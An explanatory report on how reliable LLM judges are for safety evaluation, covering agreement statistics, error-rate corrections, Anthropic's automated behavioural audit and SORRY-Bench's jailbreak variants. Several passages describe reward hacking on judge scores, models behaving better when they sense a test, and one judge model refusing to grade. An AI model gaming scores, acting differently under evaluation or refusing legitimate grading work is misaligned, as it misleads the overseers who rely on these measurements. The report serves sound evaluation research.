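Judges in recent mental-health studies often agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, partly because clinicians disagree a lot. In Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues' *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were. The judge's ratings correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. A perfect judge could reach about 0.64 with clinicians who disagree this much, by the same reasoning as for the limit on Contreras's judges.

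Percentage agreement can be high even when kappa is modest. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of verdicts about harmful counselling, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Safety can be harder to judge than other qualities of the same advice. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, counts a judge as agreeing with a clinician if their scores are within one point. Agreement was 93% on conversational quality but 79% on clinical safety, the lowest of six criteria. The judge scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians on average, which the paper calls a desirable direction for an evaluation standard. That is reasonable if the judge only screens responses for a person to review, but the published average would make an assistant look almost a full point less safe than clinicians think it is. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of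 Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), the judge agreed with individual clinicians more often than they agreed with each other on overall preference, but less often on safety.

A judge's strictness can also vary between criteria, so subtracting the same constant from all its scores wouldn't correct them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings with clinicians' ratings of conversations involving suicide risk. In the most common type of disagreement, about 46 of 232, GPT-4o gave a rating of high potential for harm where a clinician gave one of best practice, at the opposite end of the scale. But GPT-4o was more lenient than the clinicians on whether the chatbot guided the user towards human care.

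Mock, Chen and colleagues' *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and chatbots and used a judge model to score them on 22 safety criteria. To choose the judge, the study compared models' verdicts with those of ten clinicians on 30 conversations, each reviewed by three of the clinicians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority verdict 91% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 89%.

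Most of those verdicts were that a criterion didn't apply. When both the majority and the judge rated the chatbot's handling of a situation, Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Alpha among the clinicians was 0.55, apparently across all the verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.63 with the majority on that full set. Agreement with a majority tends to be higher than agreement between individuals, but these are still respectable results for a difficult task. The clinicians themselves could not agree, for example, on how actively a chatbot should ask about risk when asking might introduce new worries.

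Claude Sonnet 5.5's 0.66 is based on 58 verdicts, fewer than three per criterion on average. The study reports failure rates for single criteria, such as 52% for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may be the judge's errors, but the clinicians' labels cover too few verdicts per criterion to show how many.

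## How judge errors distort reported rates, and what human labels can correct

A reported failure rate, such as the 52% in SAFE-Teen, depends on how common real failures are, how often the judge misses them and how often it flags acceptable responses. A developer who uses human labels to measure the judge's two error rates can then estimate the true failure rate from the share of responses the judge flags.

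### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose 2% of a model's responses violate a behaviour policy, and the judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a true-negative rate (TNR) of 95%. Among 10,000 responses there are 200 violations, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 acceptable responses, which adds 490. The developer sees 670 flags and reports a violation rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 27% of the flagged responses are real violations.

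If $r$ is the true violation rate, the judge will on average report

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \text{TPR}\cdot r + (1-\text{TNR})(1-r)$$

When violations are rare, almost every response is acceptable, so even a low false-positive rate (1 − TNR) produces many false alarms. With this judge, a model that never broke the policy would be reported at 5%. The false alarms and the missed violations cancel out when the true rate is

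$$\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{(1-\text{TNR})+(1-\text{TPR})}$$

which is one third in this example. The judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) calls the attack success rates from its judge "conservative lower bounds" because, on 270 responses with human labels, the judge missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged only 10 acceptable responses. The paper gives these as rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 responses. Since 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, the sample must have contained about 195 violations and 75 acceptable responses. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the violations and flagged about 13% of the acceptable responses. With these error rates, it overstates violation rates below about 50% and understates rates above that. It understated the rate in this sample, which was 72%, but it would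 report 17% for a model that violates 5% of the time if its error rates stayed the same.

### When the safer model looks worse

A judge's false-positive rate can also differ between models. For example, model B might explain the dangers whenever it declines a request, and the judge might often mistake these explanations for harmful content.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 4% | 2% |
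| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 6% |
| Violations flagged, per 10,000 responses | 360 | 180 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, per 10,000 | 288 | 588 |
| Reported violation rate | 6.5% | 7.7% |

Model B is twice as safe as Model A but gets a worse score, even though the judge agrees with the human labels on 97% of A's responses and 94% of B's. As with the trivia judges, the score is furthest off when all the errors go in one direction. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) analyze how judge errors affect rankings. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of each model's responses, then in the worst case the two models' true rates would have to differ by more than ten points for the judge to rank them correctly.

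### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

For the first example, this is 0.017/0.85, or 2%. With each model's own error rates, the formula also gives 4% for model A and 2% for model B. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable responses at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

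Developers don't know the judge's error rates exactly. They estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

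$$\frac{\dfrac{r_{\text{obs}}(1-r_{\text{obs}})}{n} + r^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of violations and acceptable responses in the calibration set.

In the first example, $n$ is 10,000. A developer who ignored the calibration error would report 2% with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. If the error rates came from 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled acceptable responses, the real interval would run from zero to about 7%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 acceptable responses, because a small error in the false-positive rate applies to 98% of the model's output. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample to find out which kind of response contributes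 more uncertainty, then labelling more of that kind.

Their simulations used a less accurate judge, 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. To estimate the 2% rate to within one point, the developer would need about 3,700 labelled acceptable responses. Labelling about 750 random responses and ignoring the judge would be just as precise. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. If the judge is right about 95% of violations and 95% of acceptable responses, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94% for the corrected judge to do better. If it is right about 90% of each, the range narrows to 17% to 83%. Many of the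 violation rates that matter most in safety work are below this range.

Chatbot Arena is a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None of the seven judges tested on it was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

A developer with few labels can supplement them with other knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. For example, if the developer were certain that the false-positive rate was between 4% and 6%, a reported rate of 6.7% would correspond to a true rate between 0.8% and 3.1%. The developer has to justify the limits, because the estimate can be wrong if they are.

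Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this with many judge verdicts and a small human-labelled set, using responses from the Alpaca 7B model. In the example above, the best estimate is 2%, but the interval runs from zero to 7%, so it couldn't support a claim that the rate is below 5%.

### Combining judge scores with human labels

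Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses human labels to measure how far the judge's average is off. It doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates.

Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 responses. People label another 200 responses, chosen at random from the same source, and find five violations, or 2.5%. The judge flags 15 of the same 200, or 7.5%, so its rate on them is five points too high. Subtracting five points from 6.7% gives an estimate of the true rate, 1.7%.

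The same calculation can start from the human labels:

$$\hat r = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $h$ is the human rate on the labelled responses, $j_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's rate on those same responses, and $j_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the unlabelled ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the result is 2.5 + (6.7 − 7.5), or 1.7% again. The judge flagged slightly more of the labelled sample than of the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain more violations than usual. The method therefore lowers the human rate.

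That adjustment is too large here, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. With $\lambda = 1$ and the error rates from the first example, the variance would be about two and a half times that of the human labels alone. Later versions of the method choose $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. When there are many more judge scores than human labels, the best value is close to the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. In this example it is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 2.3%. The 200 human labels are then as informative as nearly 260 would be without the judge. If the judge's labels were uncorrelated with the human labels, $\lambda$ would be zero and the estimate would be the human rate.

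### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do much better. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge labels, the judge's scores can multiply the value of each human label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If a judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model gives a good response, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, no matter how many responses the judge scores.

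The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels, an unbiased estimate, and a method that doesn't model how errors depend on the prompt. In a revised version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues state explicitly that the labelled responses must be an independent random sample, not chosen using the judge's scores.

The paper presents the result as a problem for evaluating frontier models, which may be more capable than the judge. The condition applies much more widely in safety testing, where a good response is a safe one, so the bound holds whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model misbehaves. In the first example, the judge may be far more capable than the model, but it disagrees with people on 5.1% of responses, while the model violates the policy on 2%. The actual factor is 1.29, well below the limit. For a model that violates the policy once in a thousand responses, the bound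 holds unless the judge is right more than 99.9% of the time.

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people label 2% of responses as violations, a judge that flagged a random 2% would agree with them about 96% of the time and report the correct rate, but its flags would give no information about which responses are violations.

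In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, as G-Eval does, raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

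Developers can get around the limit by using the judge to choose which responses people label. In the first example, 27% of flagged responses are violations, compared with about one in 470 unflagged ones. If people labelled equal numbers from each group and the developer weighted the results by group size, the estimated violation rate would be about as precise as one from 3.6 times as many randomly chosen responses. But the unflagged sample must be large enough to include some of the violations the judge missed.

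The bound also doesn't hold where judging is much easier than the task. A model may fail to resist a clever adversarial prompt, while a judge can easily recognise working instructions for a weapon in the response. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises to four.

### What these corrections cannot repair

Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains unbiased even if violations are much more common in the calibration set than in the responses being tested, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. A developer can therefore collect violations from red-teaming instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use. But the formula requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both sets, and the widely varying results for HarmBench's classifier give reason to doubt that it will.

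Error rates from another model can be just as misleading. If the developer corrected the rates for models A and B with the average false-positive rate of 4.5%, the corrected rates would be 2.3% for A and 3.7% for B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would be slightly larger than before.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which a judge, Mistral Large, graded two models' responses to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

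| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and gave the wrong model a lead that looked statistically reliable. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval did not contain the true value. A judge with a J of 0.09 is barely better than guessing, so developers should rarely see errors this large with a decent judge.

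In mathematics, where the judge was better, the difference in J between the models could have been zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim if the values are low or differ.

A correction also can't help if the labels measure the wrong quality. When GPT-4 judged diet advice, it agreed with lay raters far more often than with dietitians. Correcting its scores with lay labels would accurately estimate what lay raters think. Contested labels create the same problem. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human labels a developer needs for a given precision, concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for normative judgments such as safety.

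Reference labels sometimes come from a model instead of people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

Removing a suspected bias can also make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted for summary length on SummEval, where length correlates at 0.79 with people's scores. After the adjustment, the method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. Developers need to decide whether length is a legitimate part of quality before they correct for it.

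### Choosing responses by their scores

A judge's average error rate, even when estimated accurately, doesn't describe its errors on responses chosen for their scores. The red-team audit corrected its success rates because a false positive becomes likely over many attempts. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive among 100 acceptable responses is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the judge's errors depended only on the prompt, the chance would stay at 1%.

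Developers also select in the opposite direction when they use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. If all 16 responses to a prompt are harmful and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes as safe is 81%.

Scores on a scale have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest score usually belongs to a response that is both good and lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

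$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

when the candidates share no common error. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 16 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.77. If the standard deviation is one point and half the variance is noise, the winner will score 1.77 points above average but really be only 0.88 points better.

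Selecting only changes that appear to help makes this worse. Suppose a change really lowers a model's score by one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to add about half a point on average. Scoring the selected change again on new prompts removes the luck but leaves any bias that the judge repeats.

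A judge that correlates reasonably well with people overall can still be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Choosing responses by the judge's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have, partly because 67% of pairs had tied scores. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, switching to pairwise comparison raised this percentage from 21% to 61%.

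In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were also less accurate at picking the one correct result from a group that included four to seven flawed ones than at choosing between it and a single flawed one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with a pair and at most a fifth of the time with the larger group.

Selection can still be useful despite these errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that best-of-N selection and revision guided by a judge consistently improved responses to open-ended tasks. A real improvement of 0.88 points is worthwhile, provided the developer reports it as 0.88 rather than 1.77.

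### Training on judge scores

In reinforcement learning with a judge, a model writes responses, the judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many responses, but bias raises the score for the same feature every time. If a judge favours apologies, the model can raise its score by apologising more, even if its answers don't become safer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises this way but true quality doesn't.

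Training also makes the calibration labels outdated, because the judge's error rates were measured on the old model's responses and training favours responses that the judge overrates. A developer therefore needs new human labels for the trained model's output.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that models trained on the initial rubrics improved early, then quickly declined in both win rate and benchmark scores. Refining the rubrics by comparing several excellent, varied responses delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

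*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges without reference answers on coding and mathematics problems whose solutions can be checked. Choosing the best of 16 coding solutions by judge score inflated scores in the same pattern as training did. On 300 answers to competition mathematics problems, the judge's score exceeded the true success rate by 14 points with strict instructions and 29 with lenient ones, even before any selection. Having judges commit to their own solutions first helped those that could solve the problems but hurt one that couldn't.

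Modest gains can be hard to interpret. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on Gemini 3 Flash's rubric scores raised a model's average score on 81 prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The team used those same prompts to pick the best version of the model, so some of the gain may be luck. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. But the responses became a third shorter, so the model didn't raise its score simply by adding text.

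The choice of judge also matters. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and skipping responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any one judge. This was also true on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, so the model probably didn't improve only by learning to score well with the judges.

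*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked for reward hacking by having two judges from other model families score the trained model's answers without seeing the training rubric. The gains remained but were small. In one setting, one judge's score rose from 0.637 to 0.648. Both judges had a correct reference answer, which a judge of harmlessness usually lacks.

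A small number of human labels can also improve the reward itself. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model propose judging criteria, combined them with existing measures, and weighted each one using fewer than 100 human ratings. They report that the combined measure worked as well as a verifiable reward, which checks outcomes directly. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, the method's rank correlation with people's verdicts on product descriptions was 0.38, versus 0.27 for an ordinary judge prompt. But on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, it was −0.03, versus 0.20 for the ordinary prompt. The travel dataset has only 72 items, so neither of those last two figures is precise.

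## How laboratories and benchmarks use and check judge models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, much of its public case for the model's alignment relied on judge scores. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores yet on an automated behavioural audit, which it calls the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The announcement mentions thousands of simulated scenarios, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number at roughly 2,000.

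### Inside an automated audit

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, describes the version used on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An investigator model starts from one of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and probes the model under test, called the target. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), play the user, invent the results of tool calls and even write the start of the target's reply. If a conversation is unproductive, it can rewind and try again. A separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour on about 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty, character and anything that might interfere with evaluation. Each target goes through 2,300 sessions, about two per scenario.

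People would be too slow to do the judge's work at this scale. At 20 minutes per session, one person would need about 19 working weeks to read and score a single model's sessions, and long transcripts of an agent using tools could easily take more than 20 minutes each.

The number of sessions a judge can read matters most for rare behaviour. If a model sabotages its task in one session out of 1,000, a sample of 2,300 sessions has a 90% chance of including at least one case, compared with 10% for 100 sessions that someone reads by hand. A judge that misses 30% of such cases still has an 80% chance of finding at least one in the larger sample.

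A person can then read the sessions the judge flagged. A confirmed case of sabotage is good evidence even if the judge is often wrong elsewhere. Someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged sessions before trusting a reassuring score.

The audit is also partly repeatable. A developer that switches to a new judge can have it rescore the old transcripts, which keeps the scores of successive models comparable. The conversations are harder to repeat, because the investigator responds to whatever the target does. Two models that start from the same scenario can end up in different situations, and one may score better only because the investigator put less pressure on it. Comparing the judge's scores with human labels for the same transcripts would not reveal the difference in pressure.

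### What the best score means

Anthropic had earlier called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date "on our automated behavioral audit", ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. This is a ranking on one test, and judges have generally been better at ranking models than at measuring absolute levels. People who repeat the claim can easily drop the quoted qualification, which extends the claim to everything the audit doesn't test.

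Other results for Opus 5.5 were more mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its rate of harmless answers to single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it acted as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The audit covers different situations, so these results don't contradict it, but a reader who saw only the headline score wouldn't expect them.

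The ranking would also be less informative if Anthropic had used audit scores to choose between versions of the model during development. Choosing this way would favour versions that the judge overrates, as best-of-N selection does.

Anthropic's alignment assessments use evidence besides the audit. The contents list of one system card includes reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use and a review of training data. Pilot reports are an especially useful check on the audit because they come from real work rather than an investigator model's simulations. The card also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the text but adds little independence if the judge is also a Claude model.

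### Checks on the audit

Anthropic has tested whether its models rate transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that this shifted ratings in Claude's favour by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

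This test isolates the label's effect because the transcript stays the same. It doesn't test whether a Claude judge prefers Claude's style, or shares its assumptions about what a good answer looks like, when the source isn't named. A comparison with a judge from another company, like the one in the study of dental coaches, would come closer to testing that. Neither test measures accuracy, since a judge can be equally lenient towards every model.

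Some evidence against crude favouritism comes from 2025, when Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own. Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but had some concern about misuse and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) in every model except OpenAI's o3. Its own models therefore did not come out best on these two points. The auditing agent was only one part of the assessment, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate the judge was.

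A perfect judge would still give misleading scores if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the audit then increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other evaluations changed little. The original scores may have described the transcripts correctly but slightly overstated how well the model would behave in ordinary use.

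Outside testing doesn't necessarily cover alignment. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to study how far the model might speed up AI research. METR (2026) writes that its summary does not attempt to assess the model's alignment properties. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's announcement of the model names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators just before the sentence that presents the audit result, so a reader could easily assume that METR had checked that result.

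Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's recent cards. That is one reader's impression. Publishing more also has a drawback, because a detailed description of an audit gives critics more to question than a short summary does, even if the company that wrote it did better testing.

### A benchmark that labelled its own responses

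Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) validated the judge for *SORRY-Bench* on the same task it performs in the benchmark. The benchmark contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and 20 altered versions of each request, including slang, persuasion, translations and ciphers. The judge decides whether a response fulfils the request or refuses it. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. A response that begins "Sure, here is my response" but provides nothing useful counts as a refusal.

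Six members of the team labelled 7,040 responses, half of them to the original requests and half to altered ones. Responses to the altered requests were harder to judge. Some models only repeated a translated request, and some replied to a cipher with nonsense, which the team counted as refusal. The team used 2,640 of the labels to fine-tune judges and the other 4,400 to test them. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

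| Judge | Plain prompt | Told to reason first | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.749 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.396 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.715 | 0.321 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.390 | −0.508 | 0.808 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.810 |

The value was negative because Llama 3 8B often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to judge the response, and the team counted this as disagreement. Reasoning before giving a verdict also lowered agreement for most of the other judges, but none of them had the long reasoning training of current models.

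Xie and colleagues chose the fine-tuned Mistral 7B to grade 56 models. It takes about ten seconds per pass over the benchmark, and its weights stay the same. A company can update a proprietary judge at any time and make old results impossible to reproduce.

For each of the 440 requests, six labelled responses went into training and ten into the test, so each fine-tuned judge was trained on correct labels for other answers to every request in the test. That is reasonable for a judge that will only grade this benchmark, but its kappa would probably be lower on new requests.

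Judges built for other purposes agreed poorly with the human labels in SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 2 had a kappa of 0.39 and another safety classifier, MD-Judge, had 0.36, about the same as a simple search for refusal phrases (0.37). The HarmBench classifier reached 0.53. Some of these values are probably low because the classifiers were trained to detect harm, while the SORRY-Bench labels record whether a response fulfils the request. For instance, SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, and a harm classifier could reasonably pass a helpful answer that people had labelled as fulfilment. A judge's kappa under one definition of unsafe behaviour therefore may not hold under another.

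### Following an 80% figure to its source

Other researchers cite SORRY-Bench as evidence that their own judges are reliable. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge to make models safer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Their models write out their reasoning before answering, and the team wanted training to focus on whichever of the two was more harmful. In about 15% of failures, the reasoning and the answer didn't match, for example because sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer.

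GPT-4o gave each response three harmfulness scores between 0 and 1, for the reasoning, the answer and both together. Two responses to the same prompt became a training pair if their overall scores differed by more than 0.5. The weight on the reasoning was

$$w_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}$$

where each $d$ is the difference between the two responses' scores for that part. If the reasoning scores differ by 0.6 and the answer scores by 0.2, training puts three quarters of the weight on the reasoning.

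The paper's appendix on the judge justifies using GPT-4o by citing its agreement with people in earlier work, reported as "over 80%" in one paragraph and "close to 80%" in the next. Both paragraphs refer to SORRY-Bench, and the second points to its table of judges. That table lists 78.9 for GPT-4o under a heading that reads "Agreement (%)" but also names Cohen's kappa. The figure is therefore a kappa of 0.789 multiplied by 100, not the share of responses on which GPT-4o and people agreed.

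Confusing kappa with percent agreement makes the judge look worse here than it was. About 30% of the labelled responses were fulfilments. If GPT-4o used the two labels about as often as people did, chance agreement was about 58%, and a kappa of 0.789 corresponds to roughly 91% agreement. The larger problem is that GPT-4o was used for a different task in the new study.

| | SORRY-Bench | *Alignment-Weighted DPO* |
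|---|---|---|
| Text that the judge grades | The model's response | The reasoning, the answer and both together |
| Verdict | Fulfilment or refusal | Harmfulness from 0 to 1 |
| Criterion | Substantial help with the request | A safety policy and five bands of harm |
| Use of the verdicts | Measuring how often models comply | Choosing and weighting training pairs, as well as evaluation |
| Evidence about the judge | 4,400 human labels for testing | The SORRY-Bench result and a rewording test |

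The old result carries over in part. Hu and colleagues tested their trained models on the same 440 requests and the same 20 alterations, so a yes-or-no verdict on the final answers would be close to what people had checked. The result does not extend to the scores for reasoning, because reasoning may describe a dangerous method to explain a refusal, and nothing in SORRY-Bench shows how GPT-4o would score that.

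The rewording test supports this distinction. The team paraphrased the judge's instructions and correlated the new scores with the old ones. The Pearson correlation (where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship) was 0.91 for answers, 0.67 for full responses and 0.58 for reasoning. The team interpreted all three as signs of consistency. But a correlation of 0.58 means either set of reasoning scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The paraphrase could therefore have changed many of the training weights, and the correlation of 0.67 for full responses suggests it would also have changed which responses became pairs.

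The reported improvement is too large for judge error to explain most of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful responses to the unaltered requests fell from 69.6% before any safety training to 1.8% after the full procedure. False positives must be rare at a reported rate that low, so any serious error would have to be missed violations. Missed violations are a real possibility, because training on GPT-4o's scores rewards responses that it wrongly passes, and the paper's discussion of the judge suggests that GPT-4o also graded the final test.

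### When researchers check their own data

*PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models can refuse requests in a psychologically informed way, compared its judges with people on its own responses. Two annotators rated the responses independently, without seeing the judges' scores. One comparison was with a PhD student in psychology. The two judges, GLM-4.7 and Mistral Large 3, had kappas of 0.58 and 0.56 with the human labels.

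The results by criterion were more useful than those totals. Agreement was high on whether the model refused and whether it referred the user to outside help, which are yes-or-no questions. It was lower on psychological grounding and relevance, which the annotators and judges rated from 1 to 5. Some of that difference was to be expected because of how kappa treats near misses.

The judge's ratings were also too high, so near misses don't explain all of the disagreement. Its average rating for psychological grounding was 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 higher than the other's. For relevance, the differences were only 0.18 and 0.28. The paper suggests that people compared each response with psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed whether it was reasonable given what the user had written.

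If the study had relied on SORRY-Bench, its readers would have known that a language model can recognise a refusal, but not that the judge overrated the quality the study was mainly about.

Checking a judge's labels by hand can take little work. Hu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. On the unaltered requests, each method produced eight harmful responses out of 440. Averaged over all versions of the requests, the harmful response rate was 0.81% for the new method and 1.83% for ordinary DPO. About four fifths of that gap comes from requests written in ciphers or codes, where the new method produced roughly two harmful responses out of 1,760 (0.11%) and ordinary DPO produced 76 (4.32%). In SORRY-Bench, such requests often produced nonsense. If GPT-4o, the judge, wrongly labeled garbled text as harmful, much of the new method's advantage would disappear. Two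 people could label those 78 responses in an afternoon, and labeling a sample of the unflagged ones would show whether the judge had missed any.
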